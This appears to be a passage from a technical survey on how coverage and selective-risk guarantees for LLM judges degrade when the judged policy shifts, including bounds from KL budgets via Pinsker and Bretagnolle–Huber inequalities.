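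They also prove a bound that multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it. If no response is more than k times as likely under π1 as under π0, the judge's error rate on π1 is at most kα. Padded answers became three times as likely, so k = 3 and an error rate of 10% can rise to 30%, the same limit as before. With a 99% target, the additive bound with τ = 0.2 allows an error rate of 21%, while the multiplicative bound allows only 3%. But a single response can make the multiplicative bound too loose to be useful. If π1 often gives a response that π0 almost never gave, k is very large even when τ is small.

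### Losses other than a miss

Coverage counts every miss equally, but a developer whose judge rates answers from 1 to 5 may care more about the size of the errors. The judge could then return a range of ratings, with a loss equal to the distance from the human rating to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the rating is inside it. In conformal risk control, the developer widens the range until the average loss on the calibration set, plus a small correction for the set's size, is below a target. The expected loss on a new response exchangeable with the calibration set is then also below the target.

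Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended this to data that are not exchangeable. The loss must lie between two limits A and B and must not increase as the range widens. Their theorem has the form of Barber's, with the sum of distances multiplied by B − A. The underlying fact is that the mean of a quantity between A and B changes by at most (B − A)τ between two distributions at distance τ. Applied to the developer's case directly, it gives

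expected loss on π1 ≤ target + (B − A) · τ

For ratings from 1 to 5, the loss lies between 0 and 4. With a target of 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the expected loss can rise to 0.7. This limit is more than double the target because it covers the case where the judge and rater are four points apart on every new response.

Farinhas and colleagues tested the weighted method on simulated data in which each item has up to ten labels, with a target of missing at most 20% of the true labels. When the data changed abruptly, the standard method missed 24.6% and the weighted one 19.6%. Under steady drift, the figures were 22.5% and 18.2%. Both methods met the target when the data did not change.

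### A policy that adds a greeting

Suppose that π1 opens every reply with "Happy to help!" and then writes what π0 would have written. If π0 never opened a reply that way, this opening has probability 0 under π0 and 1 under π1, so τ = 1. Even if π0 used the greeting once in a thousand replies, τ is 0.999. In both cases the guaranteed coverage is below zero. Yet if the greeting doesn't affect the raters' labels or the judge's scores, coverage is still 90%.

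The proof used τ only to limit the change in the probability of one event, which depends on the text solely through the score. Any event about scores, such as "the score is below 0.6", is also an event about the prompt, response and label that produced them. Since TV distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, it is never larger between scores than between texts. In the greeting example, the distance is 0 between scores and 1 between texts. Barber and colleagues therefore state their theorem for R(Z), and they warn that the version for raw data may be much looser, especially when a change affects only features that the predictor ignores.

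The difference is large for language models because small changes in token probabilities accumulate over a long response. If, at each token, π1 has a 1% chance of writing something that π0 would never write, 99.3% of its 500-token responses contain at least one such token, and τ is 0.993. Most of those tokens may be matters of style that affect no verdict, or they may be the invented details that mislead the judge, but τ is the same in both cases.

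### Distances between scores

Comparing the judge's outputs on responses from both policies needs no raters, but it does not bound the loss of coverage. Suppose the judge rates plain and padded answers alike as 95% likely to be acceptable, while people accept only the plain ones. Training can then triple the share of padded answers and lower coverage by 20 points without changing the distribution of the judge's outputs. Coverage depends on the scores of the labels people give, and for π1 those require fresh human labels.

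With such labels, several distances give a tighter limit than total variation. Coverage is the share of scores at or below the threshold, so the coverage lost is the gap at that threshold between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. The largest such gap at any threshold is the Kolmogorov distance, which is never more than the TV distance between the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) bounds lost coverage by Kolmogorov distances and notes that they are often much smaller than the corresponding TV distances.

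Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that total variation does not reflect where on the score scale two distributions differ. If a tenth of the responses move from a score of 0.02 to 0.06, and the threshold is 0.60, the TV distance is 0.1 but coverage does not change. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which for scores is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, here 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. They bound the loss of coverage by √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance and L is the highest density of the calibration scores.

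The square root and the density make this bound much weaker. If half of the scores lie within a stretch 0.1 wide, L is at least 5, and the bound on this harmless change is at least 20 points, against 10 from total variation. A confident judge's scores are mostly near zero, so L is usually high. The distance used in this bound works better as something to minimise during training. On six regression datasets, the method that Xu and colleagues built on it reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%.

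Correia and Louizos try to avoid needing labels from the new distribution. They note that the judge scores every possible label, so the unknown true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. Taking the lowest score for every response, and then the highest, gives two curves that bound the unknown curve for the true labels. With two labels, these bounds are far apart where the judge is confident. A response that it rates 95% likely to be acceptable has a score of 0.05 if people agree and 0.95 if they do not, and the bounds have to allow for both. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that the bounds may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift, and they use them mainly to choose weights for the calibration points. Their main bound is also on the gap averaged over all target levels, but the developer needs the gap at 90%.

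Another approach assumes that similar inputs get similar scores. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, bound the coverage gap by the product of three numbers: the highest density of the scores, the fastest rate at which a score can change as the input moves, and the furthest that any input has moved. They assume the furthest move is known in advance, which is reasonable for camera noise. Applying the bound to text would require a measure of distance under which the judge gives similar scores to nearby responses. This is hard to find because adding a single word, such as "not", can change the judge's score a lot.

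Their experiments also show that coverage can fall far when inputs shift. They calibrated image classifiers to 80% coverage and then added increasing noise to the test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, coverage fell to 75.9% at low noise, 51.5% at medium noise and 30.0% at high noise. A large loss allowed by a bound may therefore actually occur, so the developer can't dismiss it as an artefact of the proof.

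A developer who holds both models can estimate the total variation between their policies without new human labels, because both probability densities are available. Correia and Louizos consider the estimate impractical without those densities. Estimating the distances between scores requires human labels for responses from π1, and a developer who has those labels can measure coverage directly and more precisely. With 100 fresh labels, the estimate of the Kolmogorov distance is uncertain by about 14 points at 95% confidence, while the share of the 100 responses whose human label lies in the judge's set is uncertain by about 6.

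## When the judge may abstain

A coverage guarantee of 90% can include many cases in which the judge returned both labels and so decided nothing. A developer who acts on the verdicts needs to know how often the judge is wrong when it does decide. In selective judging, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it decides is the acceptance rate, and its rate of disagreement with humans among those cases is the selective risk. (Many papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.)

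In Trust or Escalate, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and the human label is the response that most annotators prefer. Jung and colleagues designed the method to choose the threshold so that the selective risk, the judge's rate of disagreement with the human label on the cases it decides, is at most α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. At α = δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten calibration sets lead to a judge that agrees with people on 90% or more of the cases it decides.

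### Confidence from simulated annotators

The threshold requires a confidence score, and the obvious candidate is the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict. On summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, GPT-4-turbo's stated probabilities differed from its actual agreement with people by 19.6 points on average, mostly because it was overconfident.

Jung and colleagues replaced that score with one from simulated annotators. They collect preference labels from several human annotators, typically five labels from each of five people. They prompt the judge once per annotator, with that annotator's labels as examples, and average the resulting probabilities. The judge picks the response with the higher average, and that average is its confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves towards one half and the judge is more likely to abstain.

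This cut the calibration error on TL;DR from 19.6 points to 3.9 and raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. Replacing the labels in the examples with coin flips still lowered the error to 7.9 points, which is about three-quarters of the full improvement, so imitating particular people explains only part of the gain. The guarantee holds for every confidence score, and a poor score only makes the judge abstain more.

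### Choosing the threshold

The calibration procedure works through a list of thresholds, fixed in advance:

1. At each threshold, count the calibration cases that the judge accepts, n, and the disagreements with humans among them, k.
2. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk: the largest rate R at which k or fewer disagreements in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution.
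3. Begin with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step. Stop when the upper bound first exceeds α, and keep the last threshold that passed.

With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold with no disagreements passes only if the judge accepted at least 22 calibration cases, since 0.9²² is 0.098. If the judge accepted 280 cases, a threshold can have up to 21 disagreements, or 7.5%, and still pass. The gap between 7.5% and 10% allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

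Testing many thresholds normally requires a correction, because one of them may pass by luck. An older approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ among all the thresholds, which makes every test stricter. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes this unnecessary. Suppose some thresholds in the list have a true risk above α. The search can end at one of them only if the strictest of them passes, which requires its upper bound to fall below its true risk. This happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow.

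The same procedure extends to a cascade of judges, in which a cheap model judges first and the cases on which it abstains go to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the cases the earlier judges left undecided, and divide δ by the number of judges. The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so if each of those is at most α, the cascade's risk is too.

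### The test on summaries

For TL;DR, the cascade was Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Jung and colleagues calibrated it on 500 labels with δ = 0.1 and a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. A run succeeded if agreement on the accepted test cases reached 90%.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100.0% | 0.0% |
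| GPT-4, accept if stated confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade, accept if stated confidence is at least 90% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold at 10% observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The fourth method uses the calibration labels but leaves no margin above the observed disagreement. Its acceptance rate was only two percentage points higher than Trust or Escalate's, and it missed the target in more than half of the runs. In Trust or Escalate, GPT-4 made 43.5% of the accepted judgments and the two cheaper models made the rest.

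On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the cascade accepted 63.2% of cases and succeeded in 91.0% of runs. The judge also tended to abstain where people disagreed with one another. In a sample labeled by several annotators, an average of 90% chose the majority answer on accepted cases and 82% on the others.

### SCOPE

Adding a margin for an unlucky calibration set makes the judge abstain more often. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) aims for a weaker guarantee that needs a smaller margin. It requires the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances to be at most α. Both expectations also average over calibration sets, so the risk may exceed α for a particular set.

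SCOPE's calibration rule keeps a running total, subtracting α for each accepted agreement and adding 1−α for each accepted disagreement. It then uses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. For 280 accepted cases and α = 0.1, this allows 27 disagreements, compared with 21 under the exact binomial bound.

SCOPE measures confidence by running the judge on each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, the average is near one half and the judge abstains. Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half of the pairs for calibration. At a 10% target, the average selective risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Acceptance rates ranged from 24.6% to 54.3% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn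 questions, and from 59.4% to 98.3% on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models.

They also ran Trust or Escalate on MT-Bench, where it accepted between 17.1% and 22.6%. The comparison puts this older method at a disadvantage, because they took its confidence from a majority vote of five simulated annotators, which has only three possible values. Jung and colleagues used averaged probabilities, which vary continuously and give the search many more thresholds to choose from.

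SCOPE's theorem fails as stated. A counterexample is a judge that flips a coin for each verdict and reports a confidence unrelated to the result. With probability at least 1/1,024, its ten most confident verdicts on the calibration set are all correct, and the rule then finds a threshold. The judge is still wrong on half of the new cases above that threshold. The judge accepts no cases when the rule finds no threshold, so its error rate over all accepted cases is 50%, whatever α is. The mistake is to treat the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, although the threshold was fitted to the calibration cases alone.

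Badshah and colleagues took this step from *LEC* (2025), a method for selective prediction. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the usual finite-sample proof requires a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes, which the selective loss does not. That paper instead gives a guarantee that holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. The flaw probably matters little for a competent judge and hundreds of labels, as SCOPE's measured risks suggest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a follow-up on judging factual answers, returns to exact binomial bounds and a guarantee with probability 1−δ. Its judge searches the web when it is unsure and abstains only if it is still unsure afterwards. The guarantee is proved for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches for the best pair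 on the calibration data, so the paper also reports a variant with the Bonferroni correction.

### What a shift does to selective risk

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which also measures shift by total variation, notes that little theory covers abstention when the distribution changes. But the worst case is easy to derive for a fixed judge and threshold.

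Let c be the acceptance rate and r the selective risk under π0. Every case falls into one of three groups:

- accepted agreements, with probability c(1−r)
- accepted disagreements, with probability cr
- abstentions, with probability 1−c

Under π1, at total-variation distance τ, the probability of each group can change by at most τ. (If the judge compares pairs, τ is the distance between the distributions of pairs.) The new selective risk is the probability of accepted disagreements divided by the probability of both accepted groups. It is highest when disagreements are as common as possible, at cr + τ, and agreements as rare as possible, at c(1−r) − τ. The two add up to c, so

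selective risk under π1 ≤ (cr + τ) / c = r + τ/c

This holds for τ up to c(1−r), where the bound reaches 100%. A shift attains the bound by turning accepted agreements into accepted disagreements, for example by replacing good answers that the judge confidently prefers with persuasive wrong ones that it also confidently prefers. Other ways of moving the same probability do less harm. The table shows their effects for a judge like the one in the TL;DR test, with r = 0.10 and c = 0.557, and a shift of τ = 0.05.

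| Probability τ moves | New selective risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| from accepted agreements to accepted disagreements | r + τ/c | 19.0% |
| from abstentions to accepted disagreements | (cr + τ)/(c + τ) | 17.4% |
| from accepted agreements to abstentions | cr/(c − τ) | 11.0% |

The second shift adds as many disagreements as the first but also enlarges the group of accepted cases. The third adds no disagreements and only shrinks that group. The remaining shifts lower the risk. No mixture of shifts can raise the risk above r + τ/c, because the proof limits both accepted groups at once.

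A shift of 0.05 therefore nearly doubles the allowed disagreement. For prediction sets, the direct proof gives a drop in coverage of at most five percentage points for the same shift. The difference comes from dividing by c, which is necessary because the guarantee covers only the cases the judge accepts, and the whole shift can fall on those cases.

Trust or Escalate guarantees r ≤ α with probability 1−δ. Since the bound increases with r, the bound α + τ/c holds with the same probability. The developer also needs c for the chosen threshold, which can be estimated without human labels. Running the judge on 10,000 fresh responses from π0 gives c to within about one percentage point.

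Agreement can fall further after a shift when the judge accepts fewer cases. In the TL;DR cascade, Mistral-7B made 28.3% of the accepted judgments, or about 16% of all cases. For Mistral-7B's verdicts alone, the limit after a shift of 0.05 is 42%. Stricter targets have a similar effect, because a judge meets them by abstaining more. The acceptance rates below come from the test in which Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chat models and judged others.

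| Target agreement | Acceptance rate | Highest risk before the shift | Highest risk after τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.4% | 25% | 30.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 20% | 26.9% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 15% | 24.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 10% | 25.7% |

After the shift, the 90% target gives a weaker guarantee than the 85% target. A developer who expects the policy to change should compare α + τ/c across targets before choosing one.

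*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) avoids the division by limiting the probability that the judge decides a case *and* disagrees with the human, with an abstention counting as no loss. This is the probability of a single event, cr, so a shift can raise it by at most τ, here from 5.6% to 10.6%. However, the guarantee is less informative about individual verdicts, since a judge that decides one case in ten and is wrong on half of those meets a 5% limit.

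### Watching the acceptance rate

The developer can also run the judge on responses from π1 and see how many it accepts. Call this rate c1. Accepted disagreements still have a probability of at most cr + τ, so the selective risk is at most

(cr + τ) / c1

If the example judge's acceptance rate rises from 55.7% to 60%, the limit falls from 19.0% to 17.6%. When c1 is below c, this formula gives more than r + τ/c, but the limit can be tightened. The drop in acceptances accounts for c − c1 of the shift, and only the rest can turn agreements into disagreements, so the numerator becomes cr + τ − (c − c1). At c1 = 52%, the limit is 13.2%.

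Thus the limit is highest when the acceptance rate has not changed. Any change, up or down, accounts for part of τ in a way that does less harm than the worst case. If the rate is unchanged, the whole shift could have replaced accepted agreements with accepted disagreements, since that replacement does not affect the rate.

The acceptance rate is more useful as a check on the other assumptions. It is the probability of an event, so it cannot change by more than τ. If the developer has measured τ = 0.05 and the rate falls from 55.7% to 45%, either the estimate of τ is wrong or something besides the policy has changed, such as the prompts or the judge. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to classifiers, with an alarm when the acceptance rate violates a bound that holds with high probability on the original distribution. The absence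 of an alarm is weak evidence that the judge is still accurate. In tests on synthetic data and on cancer images from a new hospital, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that classifiers that can abstain became "over-confidently wrong" as the shift grew.

Badshah and colleagues saw the same with AI judges when they calibrated SCOPE on one benchmark and tested it on another. Qwen2.5-32B, calibrated on RewardBench for a 10% risk, accepted 98.2% of cases on RewardBench and 97.7% on Chatbot Arena, but its selective risk rose from 9.8% to 20.3%. When calibrated on MT-Bench instead, it accepted 50.6% of cases on MT-Bench and 50.5% on Chatbot Arena, and its risk fell from 10.0% to 9.0%. These benchmarks differ in their prompts and raters as well as in the models judged, so the shifts are broader than those from further training. The acceptance rate moved by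 half a point or less in both tests, so the researchers needed human labels to see that the risk had doubled in one of them.

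## From a KL budget to a total-variation bound

Every bound so far on the loss of agreement depends on τ, which training logs seldom include. They do include the KL divergence, because the training objective penalizes it. Some developers also set a KL budget, an upper limit on the divergence of the trained policy from the reference. Two classical inequalities convert this budget into a bound on τ, but the agreement they guarantee falls far below a 90% target unless the budget is a small fraction of a nat per response.

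### The divergence that training limits

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) defines the RLHF penalty as an average of the log-ratio over responses from the policy being trained, so the penalized quantity is ε when π_ref = π0.

TV distance is symmetric, so a KL divergence in either direction gives a valid limit on it. The direction used in RLHF, KL(π1‖π0), is more useful because training against a reward often eliminates some responses. Suppose π0 gives padded answers 10% of the time, and training removes them entirely while keeping the relative probabilities of the other answers the same. Then τ is 0.1 and KL(π1‖π0) is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, while KL(π0‖π1) is infinite and gives no useful limit on τ. Training also already samples from π1, so estimating KL(π1‖π0) requires no extra responses.

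The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, by the chain rule:

ε = Σ_t E[ KL( π1(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π0(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and the average is over prompts and over prefixes sampled from π1. A single token's log-ratio can be negative, but its average over next tokens sampled from π1 cannot, so ε never shrinks as responses get longer.

Multiplying a per-token divergence by the mean response length recovers ε only if the per-token figure is the total divergence divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens and an average log-ratio of 0.02 nats per token, and the other half have 900 tokens and an average of 0.001. The divergence per response is the mean of 2 and 0.9, or 1.45 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures instead gives 0.0105, and multiplying that by the mean length of 500 tokens gives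 5.25 nats.

### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality is

τ ≤ √(ε/2)

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof that starts with the case of two outcomes. Let an event have probability p under π1 and q under π0. The TV distance is |p − q|, and the KL divergence is the integral of (p − u)/(u(1 − u)) as u runs from q to p. Since u(1 − u) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)².

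For the general case, we can sort every combination of prompt, response and label into two groups, according to whether the judge's set contains the human label. This grouping cannot raise the KL divergence, because it can only discard information that distinguishes the policies (the data-processing inequality). Therefore 2(P1(C) − P0(C))² ≤ ε, where C is the event that the set contains the label. The same bound holds for every other event, including the one whose probability changes most. That change is τ, so 2τ² ≤ ε.

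For the padded answers, ε = 0.154 gives an upper bound of 0.277 on τ, whose true value is 0.2. The proof is loosest when the event is very likely or very unlikely. At 90% coverage, for example, u(1 − u) is 0.09, well below its maximum of 0.25. Bounds that use the judge's starting error rate remove some of this looseness. For an event near 50%, Pinsker's inequality is almost exact. A fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time are 0.05 apart in total variation, and the inequality gives 0.0501.

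The inequality gives a tighter bound when applied once to the whole response than when applied to each token and summed. At 0.00001 nats per token over 500 tokens, ε is 0.005 and τ is at most 0.05. Summing the 500 per-token bounds gives 1.12, which is uninformative because total-variation distance never exceeds 1.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Pinsker's inequality has no content once ε reaches 2, because the right-hand side is then at least 1. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published an alternative in 1978 that stays below 1 for every finite ε:

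τ ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε))

To prove the bound, sum the smaller of π0(y|x) and π1(y|x) over all responses y, which gives 1 − τ. Summing the larger gives 1 + τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least the square of Σ√(π0·π1). Σ√(π0·π1) is the average of √(π0/π1) over responses from π1, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^(−ε/2). Therefore 1 − τ² ≥ e^(−ε), which gives τ ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε)).

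Neither inequality is the best possible. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derived a formula for the largest τ two distributions can have at a given ε. The table lists its values next to those from the two inequalities. The last column is the coverage that a judge with a 90% target is guaranteed to keep, computed from Koolen's value.

| ε (nats per response) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest τ possible | Coverage kept |
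|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 41.4% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 23.6% |
| 2 | no content | 0.93 | 0.87 | 3.5% |
| 10 | no content | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 0% |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to 1.594 nats and looser beyond that. Canonne argues that Bretagnolle–Huber is more useful because its bound stays below 1 for any finite KL and is at most √2 times Pinsker's. For a judge with a 90% target, Bretagnolle–Huber extends the guarantee only slightly. No agreement is guaranteed once the limit on τ reaches 0.9, which happens at 1.62 nats with Pinsker and 1.66 with Bretagnolle–Huber. The difference is larger for a 99% target, where the guarantee ends at 1.96 nats with Pinsker and 3.92 with Bretagnolle–Huber.

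A better proof could not give a useful guarantee at 10 nats without some further fact about the policies or the judge. Let π1 be π0 restricted to a set of responses that π0 produces with probability e^(−ε). Every response in the set becomes e^ε times as likely, so the KL divergence is exactly ε, and the TV distance is 1 − e^(−ε). With ε = 10, π1 writes only responses from a set that π0 produces about once in 22,000 tries, and the TV distance is almost 1.

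Most changes to a policy are less extreme. One example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the KL divergence of the result from π0 is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, and also gives an upper bound on the TV distance. Both bounds are exact if the rewards have a continuous distribution.

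| n | ε | τ | Pinsker's limit on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Pinsker's limit is about 20% to 25% too high in each case, so most of the difficulty at these values of ε comes from real movement of the policy rather than slack in the inequality.

### Averaging over prompts

The τ that limits lost coverage is an average over prompts, and so is ε. Write τ_x and ε_x for the distances on a single prompt x. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a method for training robots under safety limits, use the chain

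E[τ_x] ≤ E[√(ε_x/2)] ≤ √(E[ε_x]/2)

The left-hand inequality applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt. The right-hand one follows from Jensen's inequality, and it is much looser if training has changed the policy on only a few prompts. Suppose the policy moved by 1 nat on the 10% of prompts that ask for medical advice and did not change on the rest. The average divergence is 0.1, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.224. Applying it to each prompt and then averaging gives 0.1 × 0.707, or 0.071. Since no τ_x can exceed 1, a change of any size confined to 2% of prompts lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points, but a change of 10 nats on those prompts raises the average divergence to 0.2 and the bound computed from it to 0.316.

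To use this bound, the developer has to estimate ε_x, and estimates from a few responses per prompt are noisy. The square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average, so the limit would be too optimistic. A safer method is to divide the prompts into a few large categories before looking at the divergences, apply Pinsker's inequality to each category's average divergence, and weight the results by the categories' shares of the prompts. The limit is then valid, and it keeps most of the gain if the categories separate the prompts on which the policy changed from the others.

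### The budget for a loss of five points

Solving Pinsker's inequality for ε gives the KL budget that keeps the loss of coverage to at most d:

ε ≤ 2d²

For d = 0.05, the budget is 0.005 nats per response, or 0.00001 nats per token over 500 tokens. If each token were a choice between two equally likely words, 0.00001 nats would allow the probability of one word to move from 50% to about 50.2%. A policy could also use the whole 0.005 nats on one such choice per response, moving the word's probability from 50% to 55%, and leave the probabilities for every other token unchanged. The budget shrinks with the square of the tolerated loss, so a 10-point loss allows 0.02 nats and a 1-point loss allows only 0.0002. The 2019 RLHF experiments used targets of 6 and 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, more than a thousand times the five-point budget.

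The KL budget must be even smaller for a judge that abstains, because its selective risk can rise by as much as τ/c, where c is the acceptance rate. At the 55.7% acceptance rate from the TL;DR test, keeping the rise to 5 points requires τ ≤ 0.028 and hence ε ≤ 0.00155. If the judge compares two responses from the policy, the divergence doubles, so the budget per response halves to 0.0008.

A small KL budget also limits how much training can raise the reward. If a reward spans a range M, its average changes by at most Mτ, so at ε = 0.005 training can raise the average by at most 5% of the range. Mroueh derives the same square-root relation for bounded rewards and cites experiments in which reward grew roughly in proportion to √ε.

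### From the penalty coefficient to a bound

With a KL budget, the developer maximizes the reward subject to ε ≤ Δ, so τ ≤ √(Δ/2) for any reward. Mroueh notes that the optimal policy is the same tilted reference as under a penalty, except that λ is set so that the divergence equals Δ. (His β in the penalized problem is 1/λ, the inverse of what most papers call β.) With a fixed λ, bounding ε also requires a limit on how much the rewards vary.

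If the rewards for any one prompt span at most M, and the trained policy is the exact optimum with π0 as its reference, a bound on the divergence follows from λ and M alone:

1. Tilt π0 by exp(s·r/λ) and let s run from 0 to 1. The policy moves from π0 at s = 0 to π1 at s = 1.
2. Let K(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(s·r/λ) under π0. Its first derivative K′(s) is the mean of r/λ under the policy at s, and its second derivative K″(s) is the variance.
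3. The log-ratio of π1 to π0 is r/λ − K(1). Averaging it over responses from π1 gives ε = K′(1) − K(1), which, after integration by parts, is the integral of s·K″(s) from 0 to 1.
4. A quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. Here the length is M/λ, so K″(s) ≤ M²/(4λ²). The integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2.

Together these give

ε ≤ M²/(8λ²), and by Pinsker's inequality τ ≤ M/(4λ)

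In the padded-answer example, M is 1. At λ = 0.74, the KL bound is 0.23 nats and the true value is 0.154, while the bound on τ is 0.34 and the true value is 0.2. At λ = 0.25, the KL bound is 2 nats and the bound on τ is 1. Since τ can never exceed 1, that bound rules nothing out, although the true τ is 0.76.

Bounding the change in odds gives a better bound for large shifts. Under the tilt, the likelihood ratio of any response is at most e^(M/λ) times that of any other, so the odds of any event change by at most that factor. The probability of any event can therefore change by at most tanh(M/(4λ)), which is always below 1 and nearly equals M/(4λ) when M/λ is small. At λ = 0.25 the bound is 0.762, almost exactly the true value.

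To keep the loss of coverage to 5 points, λ has to be at least 5M. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for its two summarization tasks, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If most of that variation lies between responses to the same prompt, M is at least about 2, because a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range. The coefficient would then need to be 10 or more. A finite M is also an assumption, since Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a linear layer with no upper or lower limit. A developer can enforce a range by clipping the reward.

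### Trained policies away from the optimum

Gradient training on a finite sample need not reach the exact optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained a small model on an exactly known reward so that the optimal reward at each level of KL divergence could be estimated. After 2 million samples, the trained policies were well short of that optimum, and more training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same KL penalty coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at "quite different values" of the KL divergence, so the coefficient alone did not determine how far the policy moved.

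To make runs comparable, they sometimes adjusted λ during training. If the divergence was above a target, they increased λ for the next update, and if it was below, they decreased λ, by at most 2% per update. This steers the divergence towards the target without capping it, so the final value can still exceed the target.

A weaker limit on the KL divergence ε holds even if training does not reach the optimum. The reference policy has a divergence of zero, so any trained policy that scores at least as well on the penalized objective satisfies λε ≤ the gain in average reward. The gain is at most M, so ε ≤ M/λ. At λ = 5M this allows 0.2 nats, 40 times what the optimum allows, and the limit on τ rises from 0.05 to 0.32. Even this limit may not hold if the trained policy scores worse than the reference policy on the penalized objective.

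Measuring the divergence avoids these problems. An exact calculation would require summing over every possible response, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes as intractable. Instead, the developer draws responses from π1, adds up each response's token log-probabilities under each policy, and averages the difference between the two sums. The paper also cites work that found biases in some estimators used in training code, so a logged figure is not always a plain average of this kind. The log-probabilities must also reflect the sampling settings. The 2019 researchers sampled at a temperature below 1 and built that temperature into the reference model, so the divergence they reported was between the policies actually used to generate text.

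For small shifts, the log-ratio of a response has a standard deviation of roughly √(2ε). This is 0.1 at ε = 0.005, so an estimate of ε from 10,000 responses would have a margin of error of about 0.002 at 95% confidence. The developer should use the upper end of that interval, 0.007, in Pinsker's inequality, which then bounds the loss at 5.9 points.

### Labels from a policy other than the reference

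*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference policy can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The labels may come from a different policy. In that case, the developer knows KL(π1‖π_ref) but needs a bound on the distance between π1 and π0.

TV distances obey the triangle inequality, so one can go through the reference:

τ ≤ √(KL(π1‖π_ref)/2) + √(KL(π_ref‖π0)/2)

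Each term can use either direction of KL divergence. If π0 is a later checkpoint of the same run, the run's log already contains KL(π0‖π_ref). With 0.005 nats in each term, the limit on lost coverage is 10 percentage points instead of 5.

The KL divergences themselves should not be added, because their sum can be smaller than the divergence of π1 from π0. Suppose the policies cite an invented court case in 0.001% of replies for π0, 1% for π_ref and 10% for π1, and are otherwise alike. The divergence of π1 from π_ref is 0.144 nats and that of π_ref from π0 is 0.059, which add up to 0.204. The divergence of π1 from π0 is 0.826. A developer who put 0.204 into Pinsker's inequality would get 0.32, which exceeds the true τ of 0.10 in this example, but no theorem guarantees that this method gives a valid bound.

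The same problem affects methods that limit each update. Achiam and colleagues cap the KL divergence between each policy and the one before it, so the budget applies per step. Twenty steps of 0.0002 nats each allow a TV distance of up to 0.01 per step, or 0.2 in total. The total KL divergence cannot be calculated from the per-step divergences.

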